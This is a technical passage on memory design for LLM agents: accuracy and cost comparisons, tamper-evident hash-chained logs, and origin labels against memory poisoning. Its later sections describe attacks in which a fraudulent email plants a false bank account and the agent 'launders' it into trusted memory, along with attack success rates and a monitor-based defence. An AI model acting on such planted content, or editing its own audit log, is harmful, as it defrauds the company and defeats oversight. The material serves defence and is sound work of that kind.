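Searching the log as well as the derived memories recovered much of the lost accuracy. The next table gives results with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. PersonaMem-v2 tests how well a system remembers a user's preferences and circumstances.

| System | LongMemEval: memories alone → with log search | PersonaMem-v2: memories alone → with log search |
|---|---|---|
| **SimpleMem** | 73.6% → 82.8% | 46.7% → 49.6% |
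| **MemoryOS** | 73.4% → 76.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| **Mem-T** | 75.0% → 80.0% | 42.1% → 49.0% |
| **Search of the raw history alone** | 81.4% | 48.7% |

On PersonaMem-v2, all three combinations beat searching the raw history alone, two of them by less than a point. On LongMemEval, only the SimpleMem combination did. An found no significant difference in accuracy between a mixed store and raw passages alone. The evidence therefore supports adding derived memories to a searchable log much more strongly than replacing the log with them.

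### Reading the whole log

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's answers to questions when it was given the complete conversation with its answers when it was given only the 20 most relevant extracted facts. The facts were extracted using Mem0 with a smaller model, GPT-5-nano.

| Benchmark | Extracted facts | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| **LoCoMo** | 57.7% | 92.9% |
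| **LongMemEval** | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| **PersonaMem-v2** | 62.5% | 69.8% |

On LongMemEval, extraction reduced about 101,600 tokens to an average of 2,909. One user first mentioned going to yoga twice a week and later said three times, but the system retrieved the old figure and answered with it. The loss was smaller on PersonaMem-v2, perhaps because extraction preserves stable preferences better than dates and changes.

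The study did not test searching the raw history. He et al. did, and found that searching beat reading everything on LongMemEval with all three models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, searching scored 90.0% and reading everything scored 84.0%. In An's test on LoCoMo, where conversations are only about 26,000 tokens long, reading everything scored 59.9% and searching scored 43.9%. A short log is therefore worth reading in full, but the extra text may distract the model once the log reaches about 100,000 tokens.

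Questions about time are a partial exception. Zhou and colleagues found that reading the raw history beat most memory systems on questions that depend on when things happened, because consolidation often removes information about the order of events. The agent needs both dates to work out whether the supplier's account changed before or after the last successful payment.

### When extracted facts become cheaper than rereading

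A memory system pays to extract facts once and then reads a small amount at each turn. A model without one rereads the whole history, but a provider may give a discount on text it has recently processed, which is called prompt caching. For $N$ turns, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the two costs as

$$C_{\text{history}}(N) = F + (N-1)c \qquad C_{\text{memory}}(N) = W + Nr$$

Here $F$ is the full price of reading the history once, $c$ is the cost of each later turn at the cached price, $W$ is the cost of writing the memory, and $r$ is the cost of each turn that uses it. For a history of about 101,600 tokens, the values were roughly $F = \$0.0265$, $c = \$0.0036$, $W = \$0.0437$ and $r = \$0.0013$. Memory is cheaper when

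$$N > \frac{W - F + c}{c - r} = \frac{0.0437 - 0.0265 + 0.0036}{0.0036 - 0.0013} \approx 9.0$$

The memory system therefore becomes cheaper at the tenth turn, and after 20 turns it has cost 26% less. It breaks even at 13 turns with a history of 30,000 tokens and at nine turns with 500,000.

This calculation assumes a burst of questions about a fixed conversation, with every turn after the first getting the cached price. A purchasing assistant may go hours between tasks, so the cache will often have expired. If every turn cost the full $0.0265, memory would be cheaper by the second turn.

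The comparison also leaves out search over raw text, which costs almost nothing to set up. An found that raw passages cost more per question than extracted items but produced more correct answers, so the cost per 1,000 correct answers was nearly equal, at $12.50 for raw passages and $11.90 for extracted items.

### A year's budget for the purchasing assistant

The following formulas extend the comparison to all three ways of using a growing log. Let $S$ be the cost of storing the log, $p$ the price of one input token, $N$ the number of times the agent calls its model in a year, $L_i$ the length of the log at call $i$, and $L$ its length at the end of the year.

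$$C_{\text{whole}} = S + p\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i L_i$$

$$C_{\text{search}} = S + eL + pNa$$

$$C_{\text{derived}} = S + wL + pNm + pVv$$

In the first formula, $k_i$ is the caching multiplier, which is 1 for a call without caching. In the second, $e$ is the cost of indexing one token of the log, and the agent reads $a$ tokens of passages per call. In the third, $w$ is the cost of turning one token of the log into memories. The agent reads $m$ tokens of memories per call and checks the original log $V$ times, reading $v$ tokens each time.

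Suppose the log grows by 4,000 tokens on each of 250 working days, reaching 1 million tokens by the end of the year. The agent calls its model ten times a day, or 2,500 times in all. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an input price of $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Writing text to a one-hour cache costs twice the input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the input price.

Extracting derived memories from the year's log with the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about 65 cents. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. The estimate assumes the same ratios as in the Mem0 experiment, where the extracting model read about 2.4 tokens and wrote about 0.8 for each token of conversation, because every request included instructions and the model also did some reasoning.

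| Way of using the log | Storage | Indexing or extraction | Reading | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole log, no caching** | Under $0.01 | None | $2,510 | $2,510 |
| **Whole log, each day's ten calls within an hour** | Under $0.01 | None | $728 | $728 |
| **Search, 2,000 tokens per call** | Under $0.01 | $0.02 | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| **Derived memories, 1,000 tokens per call** | Under $0.01 | $0.65 | $5.00 | $5.65 |
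| **Derived memories, plus 500 checks of 5,000 tokens each** | Under $0.01 | $0.65 | $10.00 | $10.65 |

The table leaves out the agent's instructions and answers, which should cost about the same in every case. Its storage figure is based on $0.10 per gigabyte per month. A million tokens of English text take up about 4 megabytes, so even a much higher price would make little difference. Large attachments would cost more, but 10 gigabytes of them would add only $12 a year at that rate.

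Rereading is by far the largest cost. Without caching, rereading the whole log costs about half a million times as much as storing it. Caching helps less than its 90% discount suggests, because the cache expires overnight and the agent must refill it each morning. Those refills alone would cost about $500 a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Sonnet 5.5 for short prompts but twice as much for long ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI charges double for the entire input once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. If that threshold also applies to GPT-6 Sol, rereading the log without caching would cost about $4,800 a year.

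The choice between searching raw records and using derived memories depends on which model does the extraction. Reading 1,000 fewer tokens saves a fifth of a cent per call, so extraction by Haiku pays for itself after about 330 calls. Extraction by Sonnet would cost about $13 and take about 6,500 calls to pay for itself, which is more than the assistant makes in two years.

If a busier assistant received 2,000 emails a month, as in the earlier filter example, and each added 400 tokens, its log would outgrow a million-token window within six weeks, and the model could no longer read it all at once. Extraction would also cost about ten times as much over the year, making it slightly more expensive than search for the same 2,500 calls. With either size of log, search and derived memories differ by only a few dollars a year, too little to justify risking a payment of 1,800 euros.

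### Delay, privacy and a growing store

Extraction mainly adds delay when the system writes to memory. Sharma and Lall measured about 2 seconds to save a turn with extraction and 0.2 seconds without it. Selecting what to read took just under 0.3 seconds in either case. A system can extract in the background, but a new session may then start before the latest facts are available.

Reading a whole history also takes time. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite the Mem0 paper's finding that Mem0 cut 95th-percentile response time by 91% compared with reading everything. But Zhou and colleagues found that highly structured memory systems could take orders of magnitude longer than simple stores to index material and answer queries, without being consistently more accurate.

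The three options also expose different amounts of private information. If the agent reads the whole log at every call, the model provider receives every salary discussion and customer address each time the agent pays an invoice. An attacker who takes control of the agent during one task could also extract everything in its context window. Search limits each call to a few passages. Derived memories may expose even less per call, but they create copies of personal information that the company must track and may later have to delete. A log in cold storage is safer than one the agent reads, but anyone who breaks into the storage gets the complete record, and the law may limit how long the company can keep it.

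Search can also become less reliable as the log grows. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieval became much less accurate as more conversation separated the evidence from the question. But search can still be useful in a long log. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 71.2% accuracy from raw search on histories of 475 sessions. A consolidated memory with a budget of 200,000 tokens scored about one point lower, which is within the margin of error, and budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 tokens did clearly worse.

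Old instructions are particularly hard to find by search, because they may share few words with the task they govern. For example, a request to pay a familiar supplier may fail to bring up a general instruction about payments above 500 euros. In the nine LoCoMo conversations that Sharma and Lall examined, the first 30 candidates contained none of the evidence for about 11.5% of questions. The selection step then discarded all the evidence for another 9.2%. It often rejected turns that only established when something happened, because they did not look relevant on their own.

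### A rule for choosing

Where the law allows, a company should keep the raw log regardless of what the agent reads, because storage costs almost nothing and deleted wording is hard to recover. Until the log exceeds a few tens of thousands of tokens, the agent can read all of it. After that, it should search the original passages by default. Derived memories are then useful as an index to the log and as a short list of standing instructions that loads in every session. Each memory should link to its source, and the agent should open that source before any action where a mistake would be serious. Reading 5,000 tokens of source costs one cent at the prices above.

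Relying more on derived memories is justified when the original passages don't fit in the agent's available context. It is also justified when the work depends mostly on stable preferences or on patterns across many conversations, provided that a test on the company's own tasks shows that derived memories work better than search. A company that must delete its log after a fixed period may have only derived memories left to use, so the extractor should save exact amounts, dates and short quotations before the log is deleted.

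Search alone is better in other conditions, especially when the log is large and the agent seldom consults it, because the company would otherwise pay to extract facts that nobody uses. Reading the whole log makes sense for an occasional audit, when a person wants the full order of events and will pay a dollar or two per pass.

The purchasing assistant should keep the approval rule, in the manager's exact words, in the short list that loads every time. It can keep the account number in a searchable memory, as long as it follows that memory's link to the day-3 email before paying.

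## Keeping a raw log in which alterations show

Checking the original email before a payment protects the company only if the log still shows the email as it arrived. Suppose an employee helped with the fraud. After the 1,800 euros have gone, the employee could change the sender's address on the day-3 email in the log to the supplier's real one, so that the payment looks like an honest mistake. An ordinary text file would show no trace of the edit.

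*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a paper laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaving none blank, and a notary or manager regularly stamps or signs the notebook. Replacing a page later leaves marks. Digital files have no binding to damage, so Haber and Stornetta use a mathematical method that lets a reader detect alterations, though it doesn't prevent them. This is called tamper evidence.

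### What to capture

After the fraud, an investigator needs to know what the agent received, what it did and who authorised it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that ordinary logs typically record a payment without linking it to anyone's intention or approval. The table lists what a more useful log would contain for two events.

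| Information | Day-3 email | Day-40 payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Result of a call to the mail tool | Call to the payment tool, then its result |
| **Content** | Full message, headers and attachments | Payee, account number, amount and the bank's reply |
| **Channel** | Incoming mail from outside the company | Request that the model generated |
| **Time** | Recorder's clock, with the email's own date kept separately | Recorder's clock |
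| **Linked entries** | The call that fetched the message | The request to pay, the recalled memories and any approval |
| **Software** | Version of the mail tool | Versions of the model, its instructions and the surrounding program |

The log keeps two times for the email because the sender controls the date written in it. In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) treat dates from outside the system as unverified claims. In their design, the memory service assigns its own times and a sequence number that always increases. The design also stores each tool call and its result as separate, linked records, and can link a decision to the result that informed it. An investigator could follow such a link from the payment on day 40 to the email on day 3.

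The log should also record changes to an agent's permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each entry give the old permission, the new one, the trigger and the person responsible. The manager's 500-euro rule is such a change. Without an entry for it, a reader of the log could see that the agent paid without asking, but not that it was required to ask.

The log should also record which memories the agent received. *Memory Projection Records* (2026) proposes recording the exact fragments that a memory system delivered, their order and a summary of what it excluded. For day 40, this would show whether the system had delivered the approval rule, but not whether the rule influenced the model, which the proposal explicitly does not claim to show.

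### When to capture it, and who may write

The recorder should save each tool result before the surrounding program trims it or a model summarises it. It should save each tool call before the tool runs. If the system crashes in the middle of a payment, the log will contain a call without a result, so the company will know to check with the bank before trying again.

Recording events promptly also makes the recorded time more informative. A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain moment, but its author might have written it months earlier. Haber and Stornetta point out that this gap disappears if stamping is part of creating the document. Their example is a telephone switch that can't process the next call without linking information from the previous one. An agent's recorder can work the same way by requiring each log entry to be complete before the agent continues.

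The agent must not be able to edit its own log. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the log could delete lines from it, and an attacker could plant an instruction to do so. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent which records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but cannot give outsiders evidence they can trust without trusting the agent's operator. They therefore separate the store of records from the agent. In practice, a separate program should write the log under its own account, with permission to add entries but not to change them, while the agent can only read the log. This also comes closer to the neutral custodian that InterPARES calls for.

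*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) applies the same principle to records of an agent's identity, such as its creation and revocation. The platform signs these records with a key the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't forge or alter them. Hood adds that the agent can't omit them either. An agent could still omit entries from an ordinary activity log, unless every action had to pass through the recorder.

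Records from outside services can reveal actions that bypass the recorder. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, a bank or mail service records each request as received, rather than as the agent reports it.

### Corrections are new entries

On day 41 the supplier phones to ask where its money is, and the manager learns that the account number was false. The recorder should leave the day-3 entry unchanged and append a new one that identifies the old entry, marks its account number as false, and gives the manager's name, the date and the reason. The log then contains both the information the agent had on day 40 and what the company learned on day 41.

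Infantado and Leroux apply this rule to every stored memory. Each change creates a new version and a matching event in an append-only ledger. Whoever makes the change must name the version they expect to replace. If someone else has changed the memory in the meantime, the system rejects the request, so one change cannot silently erase another.

*The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for logs that outsiders can check, also stores each dispute as a new entry and leaves the disputed entry unchanged. A dispute must state the condition on which its author would withdraw it. For example, the manager might dispute the new account number until someone at the supplier confirms it on a known telephone number.

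When a correction is appended to the log, an agent's search may return the false entry without the correction. Infantado and Leroux give each memory a validation state: unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected. By default, searches return only corroborated memories that are in current use. With this default, an agent would not have received the account number on day 40 unless somebody had already marked it corroborated.

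### A hash chain with four entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Take four entries from the purchasing assistant's log:

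- $e_1$: the manager's instruction to ask before any payment above 500 euros
- $e_2$: the day-3 email with the new account number
- $e_3$: the note that the agent saved about the supplier's account
- $e_4$: the payment on day 40

The recorder begins with a fixed value $h_0$. For each entry, it joins the previous hash to the entry's text and hashes the result. With $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining, this gives

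$$h_1 = H(h_0 \,\|\, e_1) \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2)$$

$$h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3) \qquad h_4 = H(h_3 \,\|\, e_4)$$

The recorder stores each hash beside its entry. Because $h_4$ includes $h_3$, which includes $h_2$, and so on, the newest hash depends on the wording and order of all four entries.

Now the dishonest employee changes the sender's address in $e_2$. The next table shows what somebody who recalculates the chain would find.

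| What the employee changes | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| **Only the email, $e_2$** | The altered email no longer produces the stored $h_2$ |
| **The email and $h_2$** | The new $h_2$ no longer produces the stored $h_3$ |
| **The email, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$** | Everything in the file agrees, but the new $h_4$ differs from any copy of the old one kept elsewhere |

Deleting the email or moving it to a different position breaks the chain in the same way. Deleting the last entry leaves the first three as a valid chain, so only someone who already has $h_4$ can tell that a payment is missing.

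If the employee rebuilds the whole chain, an old copy of $h_4$ proves that something changed but doesn't show where. A separate copy of each day's last hash would narrow the search to the first day that no longer matches. The company would still need a backup to recover the original wording.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the newest hash in a chain, a reader has to recalculate every hash after it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, shortened this work by combining hashes in pairs. They adapted the structure now known as a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle had used for directories of encryption keys.

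Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact version for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Applied to the four entries, it begins by hashing each one:

$$\ell_i = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_i)$$

It then combines neighbouring hashes until one remains:

$$a = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2) \qquad b = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \ell_3 \,\|\, \ell_4) \qquad r = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$$

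The last hash, $r$, is the root. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a combined hash as an entry.

Suppose the company wants to show its bank that the email was in the log. It sends the bank the email, its position in the log and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, $\ell_1$ and $b$. The bank hashes the email to get $\ell_2$, combines that with $\ell_1$ to get $a$, and combines $a$ with $b$ to get the root. If the result matches a root that the bank got from a source it trusts, the email was in the log.

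Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof contains at most

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares two ways to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event. A conventional hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data, while the paper's prototype, based on a Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

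The purchasing assistant's log is small enough for an ordinary computer to check its whole hash chain in well under a second. A tree is useful to the company mainly for privacy, because it lets the company prove to the bank that one email was in the log without handing over the rest. If a neighbouring entry is short and predictable, the bank could test guesses against its hash, so the recorder should add a random value to each entry before hashing it.

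A tree also makes it quick to check that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with root $r$, and has seven today. The company sends a consistency proof, which here is a single hash, $c$, covering the three new entries. If $H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, r \,\|\, c)$ equals today's root, yesterday's four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. A consistency proof usually takes more than one hash, but for a log of a million entries it never takes more than 21, or 672 bytes.

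### Why somebody else must hold the newest hash

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all its hashes, whether they form a chain or a tree. Haber and Stornetta addressed this weakness by having a time-stamping service link together requests from many clients. A sceptic can then contact the clients whose requests came just before and after a disputed document. A dishonest service would have to fabricate a chain longer than the most suspicious checker would follow. A company that runs its own log has no such clients to contradict it, so it can easily fabricate entries unless an outsider holds a hash of the log.

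Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing each day's root in a newspaper, since libraries in many places keep copies and nobody could alter them all. Surety, a company that has used these ideas since 1995, published its hashes this way. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 pointing out Surety's current hash in the *New York Times*.

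Bayer and colleagues also describe a cheaper arrangement that suits the purchasing assistant. A company chains its own accounting records and sends the final hash for each period to an outside service. The purchasing company could send its log's latest 32-byte hash to its external accountant every evening. The accountant would learn nothing about the emails, but could later show whether the log had changed.

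The hash does not reveal changes made before the evening deposit. If the email arrives at ten in the morning and the employee edits it at four, the altered version goes into that day's hash. The company can shorten this gap by making deposits more often, or an extra one before every payment above 500 euros.

The outsider must also check the log against the hash. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest, and they point out that an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular hash can safely tamper with the entries it covers. They require regular checks by at least one auditor whom the operator cannot corrupt.

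An operator can also keep two internally consistent versions of a log and show each to a different reader. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prevent this and tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the hashes they have received. *The Agent Record* assigns the task to independent witnesses. Each witness fetches the latest root, checks that it extends the last one the witness saw, signs it, and publishes the signature somewhere the log's operator cannot write. A new witness has no earlier root to compare, so its first signature does not confirm that the history is unchanged.

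Bugs in the checking software can undo these protections. Reviewers of *The Agent Record*'s verifier found that it sometimes took the key for checking a signature from the file it was testing, so a forger could have supplied a false log with a matching key. The current version treats a log as no more than internally consistent unless at least one key comes from outside that file. A separate arithmetic error allowed forged proofs for logs of more than about four billion entries.

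Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues cited MD4 as an example of a reasonably secure one, but cryptographers later learned to produce different texts with the same MD4 hash. Bayer and colleagues had planned for such failures by having the owner timestamp the document and its old certificate together, using a new function, before the old function becomes unsafe. A company that must keep its log for ten years should be ready to do this for the whole log.

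### What an unchanged log leaves open

If the recalculated hash matches the accountant's copy, the entries it covers have not changed since the deposit. They have also not changed since capture, provided the recorder worked properly and the deposit was prompt. A signature cannot prove that the log matches what the agent did, because a recorder can sign an incomplete or false account as easily as a true one. The claim of "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" in slides for *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a proposed format for signed logs, is therefore an overstatement.

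The technical literature on tamper evidence does not use archival terms, so the matches in the next table are inferences from Duranti's and InterPARES's definitions.

| What remains unknown | Archival requirement | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether the content was true** | Reliability and accuracy | The email gives a false account number | A call to the supplier on a known number |
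| **Whether the recorded source was genuine** | Identity | A thief writes from the supplier's real mailbox | Confirmation through a separate channel |
| **Whether each entry was complete** | Integrity | The mail tool cut off an attachment before the recorder saw it | The mail server's copy and the tool's settings |
| **Whether every event has an entry** | Archival bond and original order | The agent made a payment that the recorder missed | The bank's statement |
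| **Whether the text still exists** | Reproduction | A disk failure destroys the log but not the accountant's hash | A backup, which the hash can then verify |

Signed receipts can reveal some missing entries. *The Agent Record* says the log's operator should issue a receipt when it accepts an event. If the event never appears in a later root, whoever holds the receipt can prove the omission. An event that nobody submitted produces no receipt, so the company still needs the bank's records to find it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that even separate records fail if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

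### Proposed formats for agent memory

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not produced one for agent memory. The 2026 proposals described here are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months unless their authors renew or replace them. A draft's intended status is only what its authors hope it will achieve.

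*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. The table compares it with three other proposals.

| Draft | Subject | Evidence of alteration | Intended status | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantado and Leroux | Stored memories and their history | Optional hashes and signatures | Informational | 20 January 2027 |
| *The Agent Record* | Logs of an agent's identity, history and memory | Hash chain, Merkle tree and witnesses | Informational | 13 February 2027 |
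| Sharif | Logs of an agent's actions | Hash chain | Standards track | 19 February 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Records from users, agents and services | Optional public log | Informational | 11 March 2027 |

Infantado and Leroux's draft, PAMSPEC, covers agent memory most fully. It prohibits silent rewriting of the ledger but does not require hashes, so a conforming system could still give outsiders no way to detect a rewrite. The draft also looks unfinished, because it lists its standard memory types twice and includes tool calls and results in only one of the lists. According to its own text, it is not an IETF standard.

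*The Agent Record* is already in use at a registry for more than 600 AI agents. It stores only hashes of memories, which a later session can use to check that its notes have not changed. As of the August draft, no independent developer had built a working verifier from the text alone.

Other drafts cover narrower needs. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording conversations. Its first version expired in August, but a revised version remained in circulation after that. *Agent Persistent State Profile* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a storage service for agent data. ApertoMemory encrypts and signs memories so that users can move them between systems, and SAIHM anchors its audit records on a public blockchain.

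Certificate Transparency is better established than any of these drafts. The IETF reviewed and published its second version, though as an experimental protocol rather than a standard. A company building a log now can use Certificate Transparency's tree construction and treat PAMSPEC as a checklist of fields. It should keep the log in a plain, documented format that it can convert later, since none of the proposed memory formats is certain to last in use.

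## Recording where each entry came from and limiting what it may trigger

After the fraud, the log can show that the new account number came from an email. To prevent the payment on day 40, the software running the assistant needs that information beforehand, along with a rule about what an emailed number may be used for.

When a program writes an entry to memory, it also stores an origin label that records the channel the content came through, such as the manager's own typing, the mail tool or the company's supplier register. The content's wording does not affect the label, so an email that begins "verified by your finance department" gets the same label as any other email.

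*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* explains that a model cannot reliably tell which source in its context window a statement came from, so a program outside the model has to set each entry's source label. For example, the program that calls a mail tool can record mail as the source without having to infer it. In Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi tested, a program can mark an entry as less trusted than the program itself, but never as more trusted.

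A label limits an entry's authority, meaning what the entry may cause without a further check. It doesn't show whether the entry is true. A genuine notice of a new bank account is labeled untrusted if it arrives by email, and a number that the manager mistypes is labeled trusted.

### How the email loses its origin

On day 3, the program labels the fraudulent email untrusted. The assistant then writes its note about the account in its own words, and a simple memory system correctly records the assistant as the author. Nobody told the assistant to hide where the information came from, but the paraphrase has lost its link to the email. On day 40, the assistant reads the note as something the company already knows.

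Xu and colleagues found that one small model laundered nearly every memory. On the same AgentDojo-based scenarios, they found laundering rates of 96% to 100% for all six open models they tried. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

Telling the model to mention its sources does not solve the problem. When notes stated their origin in readable text but no program checked the resulting action, attacks on a set of artificial scenarios still succeeded 97% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and every time with Llama3-8B. A remark such as "from an email, sender not verified" helps a manager who reads it, but the agent may still make the payment after recalling the note.

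Content can also lose its origin when it passes through a trusted tool. If the assistant sends the supplier's details from the email to an internal spreadsheet program for formatting, the result comes from a company tool but still contains the fraudster's number. An attacker can also create false agreement in a system that counts matching entries by placing the same claim in several documents.

### Louck's construction

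*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design called TMA-NM in which none of these three routes can raise an entry's authority. A program called the monitor sets each entry's label when the entry is written, and neither the model nor an attacker can change the label.

| Where the content came from | Label | What the entry may do |
|---|---|---|
| **The user, or an authenticated tool on an approved list** | Trusted | Drive a consequential action |
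| **The agent's own writing** | Agent | Inform the agent's answers |
| **Anything else, such as an email or web page** | Untrusted | Appear in an answer with its origin shown, but not drive an action |

A consequential action is one such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data to somebody outside. The labels have a fixed order:

$$\text{untrusted} < \text{agent} < \text{trusted}$$

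An entry inherits the label of its least trusted source. If the agent or a tool produces entry $m$ from sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and $c(m)$ is the label for the channel that delivered $m$, the rule is

$$\text{label}(m) = \min\{\,c(m),\ \text{label}(s_1),\ \dots,\ \text{label}(s_n)\,\}$$

The assistant's note about the bank account is untrusted because the email was one of its sources. The spreadsheet program's output is untrusted for the same reason. The monitor checks only what the assistant passed in, so it does not have to track what happens inside the program. If ten emails give the same number, all ten entries are still untrusted.

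Before a consequential action, the monitor runs a short algorithm:

1. Take the value on which the action's safety depends, such as the account number.
2. Look for untrusted entries among the recalled memories that support this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, raise the authority of those entries and allow the action.
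4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, block the action.

On day 40 the value is the new account number, which the untrusted note supports. The supplier register still contains the old number, so no trusted source confirms the new one. The monitor blocks the payment unless the manager approves it. An approval covers one tool, one account and one amount. It also includes a time and a single-use number, so the assistant cannot use it for a second payment. The approval becomes void if anyone changes the account after the manager agrees.

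Two trusted sources are independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no common source of data. The company's register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. If a clerk had already copied the false number from the email into the register, the register would match it, but the bank's service would still have to confirm it.

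The algorithm and the table of labels do not quite match. Under the table, notes written by the agent may only inform answers, but step 2 checks only for untrusted entries, so a number the assistant noted from the manager's own message would pass. A builder has to choose which rule to follow, and allowing such notes seems reasonable only if somebody has checked that the assistant copies numbers correctly.

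### What the theorems establish

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use a laundering route to raise an entry's authority without genuine approval. One theorem shows that every defence that relies on an entry's content, or on source links that rewriting can break, is malleable and allows some untrusted entry to cause a forbidden action. Another shows that a forbidden action is possible if entries are not labelled with their origin when they are written. The third shows that such labels are sufficient to prevent forbidden actions if only enough independent trusted sources or a fresh user approval can raise an entry's authority.

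All three are about a small model of an agent's memory, with three entry slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. A program called a model checker explored every state the model can reach. It found a violation for content-based defences, in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. It found none for Louck's design in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

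To extend the result to larger memories, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the small model, the model checker confirmed this starting from every state that satisfies the condition, including states the agent could never reach. Louck extended the reasoning to any number of entries and sessions with a proof by hand, leaving a fully mechanised version to future work. Louck also checked the actual monitor program on 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming sources.

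The theorems show that the decision rule has no gap if the labels are right, but they assume that an attacker cannot forge a label. A company that installs the monitor therefore still has to verify its channels.

### The benchmark

Louck tested the design on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-chat. The scenarios came from 12 fields, such as finance, payroll and healthcare. The next table shows the share of direct and laundered attacks that succeeded, and how often each defence allowed legitimate actions, depending on whether trusted sources had confirmed the value.

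| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate, confirmed: allowed | Legitimate, unconfirmed: allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| **Score for trustworthy content** | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| **Lineage tracking** | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| **Information-flow control within one session** | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| **TMA-NM** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

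Two of the rival defences had the highest laundering rate, 68%, the same as with no defence. But Louck wrote all the rivals as short decision rules that represent classes of defence, instead of running the original systems. The information-flow rule, for example, treats memory as clean, so it could not have stopped an attack from memory.

TMA-NM's 0% also follows largely from its own rule, because the monitor in this test received correct labels. A harder test used Mem0, which rewrites content as it stores it. The monitor kept its labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not alter. Attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it. The defence allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. In another test, where the agent looked up information and acted over several turns, the defence reduced successful attacks from 62% of episodes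 to none.

When the origin labels were removed from the design, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the route for raising an entry's authority, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

Louck also tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the trusted sources. One compromised source was not enough for an attack to succeed. With two independent ones, attacks succeeded 67% of the time, but requiring three confirmations stopped them. If the two compromised sources shared an administrator, the monitor counted them as one and blocked the attack.

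### Wrong labels and outdated instructions

Channel labels can be wrong in ordinary use. If the manager pastes the fraudulent email into the chat and asks the assistant to save the details, the text arrives through the user's channel. The prefilled links that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also send text through that channel that the user didn't write. A builder should label pasted and prefilled text separately from text the user types.

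Missing labels are much less dangerous than false ones if the software treats an unlabelled entry as untrusted. Xu and colleagues tested this with their own defence, PPMF, on 726 scenarios. When a fifth of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions allowed fell to 81%. When 10% of user confirmations were forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded. Marking 10% of dangerous actions as low-risk let about 11% through.

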